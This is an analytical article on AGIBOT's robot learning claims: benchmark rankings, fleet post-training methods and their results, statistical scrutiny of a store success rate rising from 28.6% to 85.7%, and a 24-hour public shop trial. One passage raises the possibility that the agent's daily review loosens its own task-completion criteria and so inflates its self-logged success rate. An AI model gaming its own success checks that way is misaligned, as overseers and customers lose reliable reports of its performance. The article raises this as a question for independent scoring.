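| System | Average success on RoboDojo's simulated tasks | Preparation for the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GO-1, July | 0.53% | Training on the benchmark's demonstrations |
| Leading model, July | 8.80% | Training on the benchmark's demonstrations |
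| GO-3 Preview, 29 October | First place, but no figure in 张 or 路 | Not specified in 张 or 路 |
| Auriga with GPT-6 Astra, 1 November | 57.74% | No demonstrations or task-specific tuning |
| Human experts, July | 76.03% | Each had over 1,000 hours of practice in simulation |

The claims are easiest to reconcile by date, since GO-3 Preview may have led until Auriga's result appeared a day or two later. It is also possible that the GPT-6 Astra it beat was running without Auriga. The harness around a language model greatly affects how well it controls a robot, so a win over GPT-6 Astra with one harness doesn't imply a win over it with others. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes another harness, Agent2Act, that gives a language model the benchmark's original instruction without extra task prompts. With Agent2Act, GPT-6 Astra scored 13.73 on RoboColiseum's second season,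 but the tasks and scoring differ too much from RoboDojo's to compare the numbers directly.

The two systems may also have prepared differently. 机器之心 stresses that Auriga attempted each case only once, without resetting the scene, and contrasts this with methods that explore the test tasks in advance. GO-3 Preview is an action policy, and policies on RoboDojo normally train on its demonstrations. If GO-3 Preview did so, its result measures how well it learns from 100 examples of a task, while Auriga's measures how well a general language model performs with none. Both could then be first in their own category, as on RoboColiseum, which ranks agents and policies separately because they generate actions so differently.

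RoboDojo's July rules instead separate verified results from all others. To earn a verified place, developers must release the exact weights they tested, with the code and instructions for reproducing the result. AGIBOT planned to release GO-3 Preview's weights by the end of the year, and OpenAI does not release GPT-6 Astra's. So unless the rules had changed or AGIBOT had released the tested weights early, neither system could have held a verified first place at the beginning of November.

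Auriga has the better-supported claim for now, because it comes with a success rate and the number of attempts. It was not far ahead on everything, though. On a measure of how well systems cope with rearranged scenes, it scored 46.3, only 2.4 points more than the next entry. If GO-3 Preview's overall success rate was above 57.74%, AGIBOT could settle the question by publishing it. (Auriga also scored 73.2% on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. That this equals GO-3 Preview's best result in the scaling experiments is a coincidence.)

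### Why a fixed test can't show learning at work

A leaderboard estimates how often one version of a system succeeds. GO-3 Preview's weights stay the same throughout the test, and dropping a bottle in one attempt doesn't affect the next. Learning is a change in the success rate after experience, so measuring it takes at least two tests with some work in between. A robot that learns quickly can therefore rank below one that never learns but starts out better.

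The scaling experiments compare several versions of the model. The improvement across versions came from AGIBOT's engineers giving the model more data or more weights, and none of it came from the robot's own failures on the 100 tasks.

Some leaderboard tasks test memory and recovery, but only within a single attempt. RoboDojo's memory tasks, for example, require the robot to remember an object that has disappeared along a conveyor belt and then pick out a matching one. Auriga succeeded in 92.99% of the memory tasks, but the robot only has to remember the object until the end of the attempt, whereas a useful note about a shelf hook has to last until the next morning. In 机器之心's examples of recovery, Auriga drops a toy, locates it again and changes its grip. That would be very useful in a shop, but the harness stays fixed during the test, and the next attempt starts without the lesson. 机器之心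 distinguishes this kind of adjustment from improvements that later tasks can reuse.

Benchmarks even discourage some of the learning that a shop needs. RoboColiseum tests every submission on a new set of hidden layouts and compares the result with the score on its fixed layouts. If a model does much better on the fixed ones, the organisers suspect that it has memorised them and can restrict its place on the leaderboard. A shop manager may want this kind of overfitting, though, because the G2 is supposed to learn the particular shelf in that store, with its own price label and hook.

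RoboDojo's tasks could still test learning. AGIBOT could start with two identical copies of GO-3 Preview running Genie Master and let only one keep notes or retrain after each round of attempts. It would then test both on the same new layouts. If the copy that kept notes or retrained did better, the difference would have come from its experience. Repeating the old layouts as well would show how much of the gain came from knowledge of particular scenes.

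The published tests make it plausible that GO-3 Preview is a much stronger starting point than GO-1. They don't show how often it would succeed when first deployed in a particular shop. The deployed version may also differ from the tested one, because AGIBOT can first train the model further on physical robots.

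## Practice on a fleet of robots before deployment

Genie Evolver, AGIBOT's system for this further training, combines simulation with physical practice. 张 gives no success rates for it. The closest thing to a result is a 3 November report in 钛媒体, *智元发布CEL群体经验学习*, that AGIBOT, Tsinghua University and the computing company 无问芯穹 had trained 96 robots together with a method called Collective Experience Learning (CEL). The report doesn't mention Genie Evolver, but that system also uses roughly 100 robots, so CEL is presumably its method for physical practice.

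### Practice in simulation

AGIBOT has two simulators that could supply the virtual half, though 张 doesn't specify which one Genie Evolver uses.

Genie Sim calculates how objects move and touch. According to The Robot Report, version 3.0 connects to RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, so a policy can complete its trial-and-error training without a physical robot. An upgrade on 28 October improved the simulation of soft objects, which are difficult because they change shape as the robot handles them. 第一财经's *智元升级Genie Sim仿真平台，攻克柔性仿真行业难题* (2026) reports AGIBOT's figure of a 96.7% correlation between simulated and physical performance. As with RoboColiseum, the simulator could overestimate performance on every task even if the correlation is high.

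Genie Envisioner-Sim 2.0 is a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record. The policy chooses a movement, the network generates the next images, and the policy responds to them. In its May announcement, AGIBOT (2026) describes a reward model that scores these simulated attempts and selects the good ones for further training. The company also compared simulated and physical attempts case by case. This check is stricter than comparing success rates, because a simulator can get the overall rate right while being wrong about which attempts succeed.

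Robots can practice in simulation without breaking parts, and a company can run many simulations at once. But the generated video held its quality for 40 to 50 seconds, while some of the tasks AGIBOT trains on physical robots take three to five minutes. A simulation can also get contact slightly wrong, so a plug that slides into a simulated socket may catch on the rim of a real one.

### Ninety-six robots learning from one another

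CEL takes its examples from other robots instead of human operators. An algorithm called FERT finds the weak point in a failed attempt and searches for a successful example. Suppose one robot keeps catching the lid while packing a phone. If another robot has closed the lid from nearly the same position, the shared model can learn what to do there from that robot's recording.

This only works if at least one robot has succeeded, which is more likely in a large fleet. If the policy gets past a difficult point in 2% of attempts and 96 robots each try once, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or about 86%. If the policy never gets past that point, adding robots doesn't help, and a person may have to demonstrate the movement.

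A second system, FATS, keeps the training going when machines break down. Faults take up 1.3% of machine time, which is like having one or two of the 96 robots always out of action.

AGIBOT tested CEL on five tasks, including arranging flowers, folding clothes and packing phones, and reports an overall success rate of 97.5%. The success rate for packing phones rose from 86.7% to 98.3%, so failures fell to about an eighth of their earlier rate. These percentages match 52 and 59 successes out of 60, though AGIBOT may have made more attempts. If it made 60 attempts each time, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true failure rate after training could still be as high as 9%.

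The trained policy also beat the average of six human remote operators on all five tasks, by up to 16.7 percentage points. A policy that only copies operators tends to inherit their mistakes, so this is good evidence that the robots learned something beyond imitation. Remote operators work through cameras and usually can't feel what the gripper touches, so the result doesn't show that the robots are better than a person packing phones by hand.

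钛媒体's short report doesn't give the hours of training or the starting rates for the other four tasks, nor does it explain how the pooled attempts change the model's weights. Two earlier AGIBOT papers on smaller fleets explain how such a process can work.

### Collecting, training and redistributing

AGIBOT's research page lists SOP (Scalable Online Post-training), a framework that updates one model across a fleet and produces large improvements within hours. In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on robots that restocked groceries, folded T-shirts and assembled cardboard boxes.

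Each robot runs the latest version of the shared model, and a person can take over when the robot is about to fail. After each attempt, the robot uploads the whole recording to the cloud. A central program trains the model on a mixture of older demonstrations and new recordings from all the robots. It gives each task equal weight, so tasks with many recordings don't dominate the training. Within a task, new recordings make up between 20% and 80% of the training examples, and their share is larger when the model fits them badly.

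The program publishes new weights after every 25 training steps. Part of the model stays frozen, so the robots download only about 780 megabytes, which takes seconds to tens of seconds. They switch to the new version between attempts. If a robot misses a shirt sleeve and a person corrects it, the correction can therefore influence the whole fleet while the other robots are still working.

Pan and colleagues used ten two-armed AGIBOT G1 robots, with four restocking groceries, three folding shirts and three assembling boxes. After three hours, the shared model succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking, 96% at folding and 98% at box assembly. The researchers tested restocking 200 times and each of the other tasks 50 times. In a separate endurance test, folding and box assembly ran for over 36 hours with no drop in performance.

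These success rates come from the version of SOP that learns by imitating human corrections, using a method called HG-DAgger. The researchers also tried RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence, but it did worse, particularly at restocking. They say this is because accurate scores are hard to learn across so many products. With HG-DAgger, a person who reaches for the right carton shows the model directly what it should have done.

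A smaller experiment, on restocking alone, compared SOP with collecting more demonstrations. The researchers started with a model trained on half of their demonstration data, which succeeded in about 57% of attempts. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised this to 61%, while three hours of SOP on at most four robots, or no more than 12 robot-hours of practice, raised it to 80%. SOP probably helped more because operators respond to mistakes the policy has just made, whereas operators recording demonstrations don't know which mistakes the finished policy will make.

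More robots also made learning faster, though less efficient:

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time to reach 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 minutes | 253 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 minutes | 287 minutes |

Pan and colleagues call the speed-up approximately linear. That seems generous, since four robots would have had to reach the target in 43 minutes to be four times as fast as one. They leave open whether the pattern continues in much larger fleets. CEL's fleet of 96 robots is that large, but 钛媒体 doesn't compare it with a smaller one.

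### What a missed socket can teach

In SOP's best results, people supplied the right movement after the robot made a mistake. Failed attempts that nobody corrects can also be useful.

Suppose a robot plugging an Ethernet cable into a socket brings the plug to the panel two millimetres too far to the left, and the plug catches on the rim. A skilled operator's demonstrations may contain nothing like this. In them, the robot pushes forward once the plug reaches the panel, so a policy that copies them may well keep pushing. A failed attempt shows that pushing from this position doesn't work. If other attempts succeeded with the plug half a millimetre off, the recordings together also show roughly how accurate the robot has to be.

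The failed recording doesn't show how to correct the mistake, though, so the robot needs a recording in which it, another robot or a human operator pulls the plug back, shifts it to the right and tries again.

Plugging in Ethernet cables is also one of the tasks in AGIBOT's August dataset for reinforcement learning, the third theme of AGIBOT WORLD 2026. AGIBOT (2026) counts 11,430 recordings in its English announcement of 1 September. They include 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed rollouts, which are the robots' own attempts. The other 9,037 are expert demonstrations and human corrections.

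The labels divide the recordings into 98,159 subtasks, between eight and nine per recording, and mark whether the robot completed each one. They also mark 5,795 stretches in which something had gone wrong, 26,493 disturbances and 10,684 human interventions. 紫牛新闻 explains that researchers can also use them to find stretches in which the robot recovers from an error.

One way to use these labels is to train a network R that estimates progress from the camera images. If the cable task has four equal subtasks (grasping the plug, carrying it, aligning it and inserting it), the correct answer after alignment is 0.75. Training reduces the error

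(R(o) − p)²

where o is what the robot observes and p is the progress according to the labels. The reward for a movement can then be the change in R. Suppose the plug catches on the rim and the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The movement that caused this receives a reward of −0.15, although the robot had grasped and carried the plug perfectly well. Pulling back and lining the plug up again earns the 0.15 back.

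R also needs failures in its training data. In demonstrations, an arm at the panel nearly always holds a plug at the socket, so the network could learn to estimate progress from the arm's position alone. It would then give a high score to a robot pressing an empty gripper against the panel. Recordings of dropped plugs would correct this.

The disturbance labels help separate the robot's own mistakes from failures caused by disturbances. If someone knocks the cable just before the plug reaches the socket, training shouldn't discourage the movement the robot was making at the time.

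### Working backwards from success or failure

Labelling every subtask is a lot of work. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a scoring model from the final result of each attempt instead. The robots practised a fixed set of tasks, so their training belongs with post-training, despite the paper's title.

The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 at every other moment. The scoring model has to work out which earlier situations were promising, and it does this by working backwards. In a slightly simplified form, the score of a movement a in a situation s is

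Q(s, a) = r + γ³⁰ · V(s′)

where r is the reward received during the movement, s′ is the situation it leads to and V(s′) is the score of that situation. Each movement consists of 30 small steps and lasts one second. The discount γ is 0.9999 per step, which makes later success worth slightly less. Success one minute away is worth 0.84 even if it is certain, and success four minutes away only 0.49. The training therefore favours quick solutions as well as reliable ones.

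In the cable example, the last movement before the plug clicks in gets a score close to 1. Repeated training carries this score back to when the plug was in line with the socket, and then to when the robot picked it up. Low scores from failed attempts are carried back in the same way. Suppose the model has learned that a half-inserted plug has a value of 0.95 and a plug caught on the rim has a value of 0.40. When the plug is just in front of the panel, a movement that half-inserts it scores about 0.95, and one that catches it on the rim scores about 0.40. If every training recording ended in success, the model would have little reason to give the caught plug a low score.

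Two robots can be in the same position and do different things, so the scoring model learns a distribution of scores for each situation. If only two of ten recorded movements free the plug, the average score is low, but the robot only has to choose one of those two. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate V from a point in the distribution that is higher when the model is confident and lower when it isn't. On their long tasks, this method scored 0.91, while a version that learned a single number for each situation scored 0.78.

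The scores then change the action policy. The target is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π_ref is the policy trained on demonstrations and λ controls how strongly the scores count. Movements with high scores become more likely, but a movement to which π_ref gives no probability stays at zero. So the demonstrations still limit what the robot can discover through practice.

Wang and colleagues ran this on 16 G1s for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and trained one model on eight tasks. Four robots practised four kinds of grocery restocking, and three robots practised each of the other tasks, which were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

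| Training | Average over eight tasks | Average over the four long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger, with human corrections | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The new method before practice on the fleet | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The new method after practice on the fleet | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On the long tasks, the average attempt was also 24 seconds faster than with supervised fine-tuning. HG-DAgger, which did very well in SOP, scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning on the tea task. The researchers suspect this is because people correct the robot inconsistently. Human corrections may work best for choosing the right product from a shelf, while learned scores may work best for tasks with many steps, where an early mistake may not cause trouble until minutes later.

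Wang and colleagues call the 0.95 a success rate, but half of it comes from long tasks, for which human evaluators gave partial credit. They gave each step 1 point if the robot completed it on its own, half a point if it needed a second try or did it slightly badly, and none if it failed. If a robot completes each step of a six-step task 91% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only 57% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% for a score of 0.68, so the improvement in finished cups of tea could be much larger than the scores suggest.

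It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from failures. Before the fleet started, the researchers had 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of them unsuccessful. Supervised fine-tuning used only the 336.6 hours of demonstrations. The new method therefore had both more data and a different way of learning, and no comparison left out only the failed attempts. The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 shows the effect of the four hours of practice, but those hours included successes and human corrections.

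The experiments in both papers also used G1 robots and started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model. Their results support AGIBOT's way of training a fleet, but neither paper tested GO-3 Preview on a G2.

### The people at the training site

"Autonomous" practice on these fleets involved a lot of human work. In *Learning while Deploying*, people recorded the demonstrations and spent another 187.9 hours guiding robots through failures. Together, these recordings total 524.5 hours, nearly nine hours for every robot-hour of practice on the fleet. During practice, operators judged when a robot needed help and took over. Each attempt also needed a label of success or failure.

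Operators also have to reset the scene between attempts. Pan and colleagues exclude that time when they calculate completed attempts per hour, so their figures overstate how many attempts a fleet and its staff can make in a working day. They list the need for human interventions or task-specific rewards as a limitation, and suggest that learned reward models could reduce that need. The Theme 3 labels would help to train such models, but AGIBOT doesn't specify in its announcement whether people or software added the labels.

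CEL is supposed to remove the bottleneck of human demonstrations. If robots can find nearly all their examples among their peers, people would have much less work to do. But someone or something still has to reset the task between attempts, such as by unfolding a shirt or taking a phone back out of its box. Robots can do some of this themselves, but 钛媒体 doesn't report how AGIBOT divided the work between robots and people.

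A training site also gives a robot far more chances to learn than a shop does. In one eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues collected 1,604 attempts, or about 12 to 13 per robot per hour. At that pace, a fault that appears once in 200 attempts would occur about once every 16 hours on a single robot, but about six times an hour across a fleet of 96. The engineers can then recreate the situation to test whether the new policy handles it, which is harder in a shop because the customer has left and the shelf has changed.

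Mistakes also do less harm at the site. If a robot drops 50 bottles there, someone can clean up, but a shop can't let a robot try out bad movements next to its customers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method doesn't explicitly account for safety, so the people supervising the robots are needed for safety as well as for good data. When Policy RSI later retrains a robot on its work in a store, it has fewer attempts to use and, if AGIBOT's claim of "no human in the loop" holds, no human corrections.

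A disadvantage of a training site is that its engineers choose what the robots practise. Pan and colleagues drew on more than 500 products for restocking, and about 70% of the 40 products in their test also came up during a typical training session. That is a sensible way to prepare for a known range of goods, but a price label that hides half a hook may never appear at the site unless someone thinks to put it there.

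## The five-day store measurement, from 28.6% to 85.7%

Ren Guanghui presented AGIBOT's figures for the G2 in the Shanghai store, where a price label hid part of a shelf hook, at the company's forum on 29 October. According to 张's report of the talk, the robot ran Genie Master and packed hot food, fetched goods and restocked shelves. It completed 28.6% of its task workflows on the first day, and the rate was stable at 85.7% after the fifth day.

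The success rate tripled, and failures fell from 71.4% of workflows to 14.3%. At that rate, a shop with 100 orders a day would still need somebody to step in on about 14 of them. This was the only before-and-after measurement of a robot learning at work that AGIBOT gave at the launch, so much of the case for Physical RSI depends on it.

### What counts as a completed workflow

AGIBOT has published the two rates without the number of attempts, the results for the days in between or a definition of success. It also has not said whether the tasks and the shelf layout stayed the same. The number of robots is uncertain because the Chinese wording could refer to one G2 or several. "After the fifth day" could mean from the fifth day onwards or from the sixth, so the system had completed either four or five daily reviews when the rate levelled off.

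The success rate can change substantially depending on how success is defined. Suppose a customer orders a green tea and a hot bun. The robot delivers the tea, drops the bun, heats another and hands it over four minutes late. This is a completed workflow under a lenient definition, but a failure under a strict one because of the dropped bun or the delay. The definition also determines whether a workflow still counts if an employee moved a box out of the robot's way.

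At the same forum, Wang Kuan said that a robot deployed in a factory has to meet agreed targets for speed, quality and stability before the customer accepts it. Yao Maoqing said that productive work must be measurable, and listed success rate, cycle time and mean time between failures. AGIBOT has published only the success rate for the store.

Who did the counting also matters. Genie Master checks the results of its own tasks, so the easiest way to get a daily rate would be to read it from the log. But according to 网易, the daily review can revise the criteria for judging a task complete. If the rate came from the log, looser criteria could have raised it even if the robot packed no more meals correctly, while stricter criteria would have hidden some of the improvement. A person could avoid this problem by scoring video from every day by the same rules.

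### Which model and which kind of learning

The robot must have started work before AGIBOT released Genie Master on 27 October and GO-3 Preview two days later. The rate was already stable after the fifth day when Ren spoke, so the first day can't have been later than about 24 October and was probably earlier. *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026), a release schedule published by 紫牛新闻 on 21 October, already said that Genie Master had achieved Physical RSI in a real business for the first time.

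AGIBOT has not named the action policy the robot used in the five-day measurement. A pre-release version of GO-3 Preview seems most likely, since companies normally test a model before launching it, but GO-2, released in April, is also possible. 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2挑战便利店连续作业24小时，测试机器人自主服务能力* (2026) reports that the public trial in November combined GO-3 with Genie Master. 物理Ai社 also describes GO-3 Preview as the base for the robots' work in the store, but in a passage about that trial. The five-day result is therefore evidence about Genie Master, and only indirectly about GO-3 Preview.

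A change to the robot's policy during the week could have raised the rate. If AGIBOT's engineers were still finishing GO-3 Preview and installed a better version on the third day, the robot would have improved without learning anything in the store.

Most of whatever the robot learned probably came from Harness RSI, which revises its notes, because Policy RSI, which retrains the action policy, is slower. In the forum report, 张 gives the store's success rate and then writes that recordings from deployment "can further" be used to improve the action policy, which also suggests that retraining is an additional step.

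The daily rates would help distinguish the effect of notes from that of new weights. Notes that accumulate each night should produce several smaller rises, whereas new weights should produce a jump on the day AGIBOT installs them. The levelling off at 85.7% is compatible with some movements needing retraining because notes couldn't correct them. It could also mean that the robot had no serious faults left to fix.

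### Two out of seven, then six out of seven

The published percentages contain a clue to the number of attempts:

2/7 = 28.57%, which rounds to 28.6%

6/7 = 85.71%, which rounds to 85.7%

With fewer than 185 attempts, a simple success rate can round to 28.6% only if the number of attempts is a multiple of seven. The same is true of 85.7% with fewer than 223 attempts. So the robot may have made seven attempts on each of the days compared, or a larger multiple such as 14 or 70. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and AGIBOT has not confirmed any of these counts.

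On the arithmetic alone, seven attempts fits the two percentages best, because every possible result is then a whole number of sevenths. With 14 attempts, both success counts would have to be even. If all counts were equally likely, that would happen slightly more than a quarter of the time. With 70 attempts, both counts would have to be multiples of ten, which would happen about once in 80 times under the same assumption.

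But seven workflows would be very few for a robot's full day in a shop. In the later public trial, six robots fetched and delivered 369 items in 24 hours, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026). If the denominator was seven, the rate probably came from a short daily test rather than everything the robot did for customers. The inference that it was seven also fails if AGIBOT averaged separate rates for packing, fetching and restocking, and the robot attempted each task a different number of times.

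The next table shows how much the number of attempts matters. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which show the true success rates reasonably compatible with each result and work better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. The last column uses Fisher's exact test to give the probability of a difference at least as unlikely as the one observed if the robot's true success rate had been the same on both days.

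| Attempts on each day | Successes | Plausible rate on the first day | Plausible rate later | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2, then 6 | 8–64% | 49–97% | 0.10 |
| 14 | 4, then 12 | 12–55% | 60–96% | 0.006 |
| 70 | 20, then 60 | 19–40% | 76–92% | below 0.0001 |

With seven attempts on each day, two successes on one day and six on the other make eight successes in 14 attempts. There are 3,003 ways to distribute those eight successes among the 14 attempts, and 154 of them (5.1%) put two or fewer on the first day. Including equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to 10.3%.

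If the robot made seven attempts a day, the measurement alone is weak evidence that it improved. One store in 20 could show a rise this large by chance, without any learning. This would matter more if AGIBOT had run the system in several stores and reported the best one, but there is no sign that it did. If the robot made 14 attempts a day, chance would no longer be a good explanation for the rise.

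The later rate was also reported as "stable", which adds evidence because it implies more than one day at that level. If AGIBOT pooled three later days of seven attempts each, the comparison is between 2 out of 7 and 18 out of 21, and the probability falls to about 0.009. However, a rate of exactly 85.7% day after day would be slightly suspicious, because a robot with a true success rate of 6/7 would get exactly six out of seven on only 40% of days, and on three days in a row only 6% of the time.

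A fixed list of seven workflows would explain the stability better. Perhaps the robot could do two of them on the first day and six later. In that case, 85.7% would be the share of the list that the robot could do, and the share of customers' orders it completed could be higher or lower. The statistical evidence would be no stronger. At least four workflows must have changed from failure to success, and if no others changed, the probability of all four changing in the same direction by chance is 1/8, counting both directions.

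### Other reasons the rate could have risen

Even if the difference is real, the robot could have had easier work later in the week. The shop in the public trial, which may not be the one where the success rate was measured, was smaller than 100 square metres, and 新智元 describes office workers crowding in at lunch and peak demand for coffee and hot food in the early morning. If the first day's attempts came during the lunch rush and the later ones in mid-afternoon, the robot would do better on the later ones even with the same notes. Any six consecutive days also include at least part of a weekend, when fewer office workers come in.

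Easier work probably can't explain the entire rise, though. If a robot succeeded at 90% of fetching jobs and 10% of restocking jobs, fetching would have to grow from 23% of its work to 95% to raise its overall success rate from 28.6% to 85.7% without learning. Such a large shift is hard to believe in a normal week at one shop, but with seven attempts a day it means going from about two fetching jobs to six or seven, which could happen if nobody controlled the mix.

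The success rate may also have risen because the robot practised the same few items until it could handle them. 机器之心 asked in a headline whether robots like this are evolving or repeatedly drilling the same test questions. Some drilling is useful in a shop that sells the same green tea every day, but a rate based on practised items doesn't show how the robot will handle next month's products. AGIBOT could report separate rates for practised and new items, and say whether attempts from practice in quiet hours count towards the 85.7%. Counting practice from the early days could lower the starting rate, because the robot chooses to practise tasks it is bad at.

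Engineers could have improved the system too, and one small repair might have been enough. Suppose every workflow includes a step, such as locating an item, that works a third of the time, and the rest of the workflow succeeds 85.7% of the time. The whole workflow then succeeds 28.6% of the time. If the step is repaired so that it always works, the rate rises to 85.7%. The rate would be the same whether the agent repaired the step by writing a note about moving the wrist camera closer, or an engineer did it by recalibrating the head camera or fixing a bug in Genie Master, which AGIBOT was preparing to release.

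I expect a robotics engineer would first attribute the rise to a poor first day, because new installations have wrong shelf coordinates, unreliable network connections and staff who don't yet know where to stand.

People often fix these faults within a day or two. AGIBOT also chose how much to prepare the robot, and if it skipped post-training for this store, the first-day rate would be low and easy to raise. In AGIBOT's *SOP* experiments, three hours of fleet practice with human corrections brought the older G1 robots to 94% at restocking groceries. The products and scoring differed, but a customer could reasonably ask for that kind of practice before the robot arrives.

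### "No human in the loop"

AGIBOT's claim about human involvement would rule out some of these explanations if it were broad enough, but the launch reports differ on how broad it is. IT之家 reports that the G2 improves without human demonstrations or debugging and with "no human in the loop". 紫牛新闻 says only that people don't have to watch the robot all the time. 网易 repeats the stronger claim, but also says that Genie Master is meant to hand "part" of the engineers' work to the agent.

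Demonstration and debugging are the expensive parts, because every new problem needs skilled people. If the agent really found the hidden hook, devised the close-up and tested it on its own, that is a considerable achievement, even if a shop assistant put the fallen goods back on the shelf between attempts.

But a person can help the robot learn without demonstrating or debugging anything. Someone may choose which tasks it practises, reset a shelf, press the emergency stop, confirm that a meal is properly packed or delete a bad note. Some of this directly affects the success rate. If a shop assistant straightens every row of bottles before the robot arrives, the robot will do better, and the log may show no human intervention. The claim also doesn't clearly exclude general software updates, which an engineer might not count as debugging the robot's task.

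AGIBOT could publish a log of everyone who handled the robot or its shelves, or worked on its software, during the week, with the time and the reason. 物理Ai社 proposes a related measure, which is how much human demonstration, analysis and debugging is needed for each new skill that passes a test, at similar difficulty and quality. For the store, that would mean comparing the hours people spent on the hook problem with the hours an engineer would normally need. A large saving would be valuable to AGIBOT's customers even if people still had to do some of the work.

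### The 17.7% gain on harder tasks

Ren's other figure for learning after deployment concerns the action policy. On some of the harder tasks, continued improvement after deployment did 17.7% better than supervised fine-tuning alone. 张 gives this figure right after saying that deployment recordings can improve the policy, so it presumably measures Policy RSI. The report doesn't name the tasks or place them in the store. The 17.7% is therefore neither part of the rise from 28.6% to 85.7% nor a further gain on top of it.

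It is also unclear whether the 17.7% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. The Chinese wording literally describes a relative increase, but news reports often use the percent sign for both. If supervised fine-tuning alone succeeded 60% of the time, a relative increase of 17.7% would raise the rate to 70.6% and cut failures by about a quarter, while a gain of 17.7 points would raise it to 77.7% and cut failures by almost half. From a starting rate of 30%, the results would be 35.3% and 47.7%.

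The comparison may also favour the newer method, since a policy that keeps training after deployment gets more data and more training time. To show that the robot's own experience is especially useful, AGIBOT would have to give the other policy the same amount of extra data in the form of demonstrations. Its *SOP* experiments included such a comparison, and practice on the robots helped far more than additional demonstrations did. A gain of 17.7 points is therefore quite plausible, although people were correcting the robots in the *SOP* experiments.

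### A control for the store

The most direct control would be a second G2 in the same shop with learning switched off. Both robots would start with the same weights and notes, and each order would go to one of them at random. Engineers could still make repairs, as long as they made each one to both robots. Busy hours, weekends and a bad first day would then affect both equally. If only the learning robot improved, its experience would be the likely reason.

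Two robots in a small shop can get in each other's way, so AGIBOT might prefer to use one robot and swap its notes, which is easy because they are separate from the weights. After the fifth day, the robot would handle some orders with its first-day notes and others with its latest ones, in random order. Someone who didn't know which notes were loaded would score the video. The robot would have the same cameras, shelves and calibration throughout, so a difference could only come from the notes or from chance.

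Saving the weights from both dates would separate the two routes as well:

| | First-day weights | Latest weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First-day notes** | Starting point | Shows the effect of retraining |
| **Latest notes** | Shows the effect of the notes | Shows the combined effect |

The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate ones. For example, a note that sends the left wrist to the hook could help the old policy a lot but only slow down a new policy that already does this without the note.

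If the notes really raise the success rate from 28.6% to 85.7%, a test of 20 attempts with each set of notes would show a statistically clear difference about 95% of the time. For a gain of 17.7 points from 60%, a 90% chance of detection would take about 140 attempts with each set. A robot that works all day could manage either test, and AGIBOT could still run one on these notes if it kept a copy of the first day's memory.

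## The 24-hour public trial with six robots

AGIBOT ended its autumn launches with a public test. From 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026 until 10 a.m. the next day, six G2s worked in an open convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district, and the livestream drew over two million viewers. According to 界面新闻's *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验* (2026), all six ran on GO-3 Preview, and Genie Master divided the work among them. 机器之心's *便利店打工24小时后，智元两名机器人员工「转正」失败* (2026) describes the rise from 28.6% to 85.7% as the result of a test before the livestream.

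### Six jobs, four shifts and some difficult customers

Each robot had a name and a job. Ahao greeted customers, Huobao fetched and packed goods, and Juanwang patrolled the shelves and restocked them. Kashao made coffee, Dingjiang served hot food and ran the till, and Lengjie cleared the tables. Genie Master was supposed to keep them out of one another's way by scheduling two jobs at different times if they needed the same spot at a shelf. If a robot broke down, Genie Master had to check whether another one had the right tool and was free, then arrange for that robot or a person to take over.

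新智元 lists a lunch rush from 13:00 to 14:25, an evening rush from 19:00 to 20:00, a night shift from 22:00 to 06:55 and a breakfast rush from 07:00 to 09:00. These periods total 13 hours and 20 minutes, though the robots were reportedly also on duty between them.

Ordinary customers came in, and AGIBOT also invited people to make the robots' work harder. 紫牛新闻, whose reporter watched online, describes testers who asked for a sugar-free cola that looked almost the same as the ordinary one, jumbled a rack of chewing gum, and blocked the way with a box and their own bodies. 机器之心 adds that testers shook a container while a robot was picking up food. The robots found the right cola, put the gum back and drove around the obstacles. These tests are much closer to shop work than a benchmark is, but the reports don't give the number of attempts at each one or a success rate.

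### What the 1,730 tasks consist of

The robots completed 1,730 tasks in the 24 hours. 孙 and 游 (2026), in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, attribute this total to the company's own statistics.

| Task | Reported number | Share of total | Average interval | Robot's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer greetings (Ahao) | 683 | 39.5% | 2 minutes | Passed |
| Pickups and deliveries (Huobao) | 369 | 21.3% | 4 minutes | Passed |
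| Restocking patrols (Juanwang) | 277 | 16.0% | 5 minutes | Did not pass |
| Coffees (Kashao) | 147 | 8.5% | 10 minutes | Passed |
| Table cleanings (Lengjie) | 128 | 7.4% | 11 minutes | Did not pass |
| Hot meals (Dingjiang) | 126 | 7.3% | 11 minutes | Passed |

About two fifths of the tasks were greetings, which depend on speech and need little of the physical skill that GO-3 Preview is meant to provide. Excluding greetings leaves 1,047 tasks, or about 44 an hour across the other five robots.

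Gasgoo describes the 683 as customers served, while *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) describes them as occasions when robots greeted or served customers. But the six numbers add up to 1,730, so AGIBOT must have counted the greetings separately from the food and deliveries. If Ahao welcomes a customer who then buys a green tea, a coffee and a bun, that could count as four tasks.

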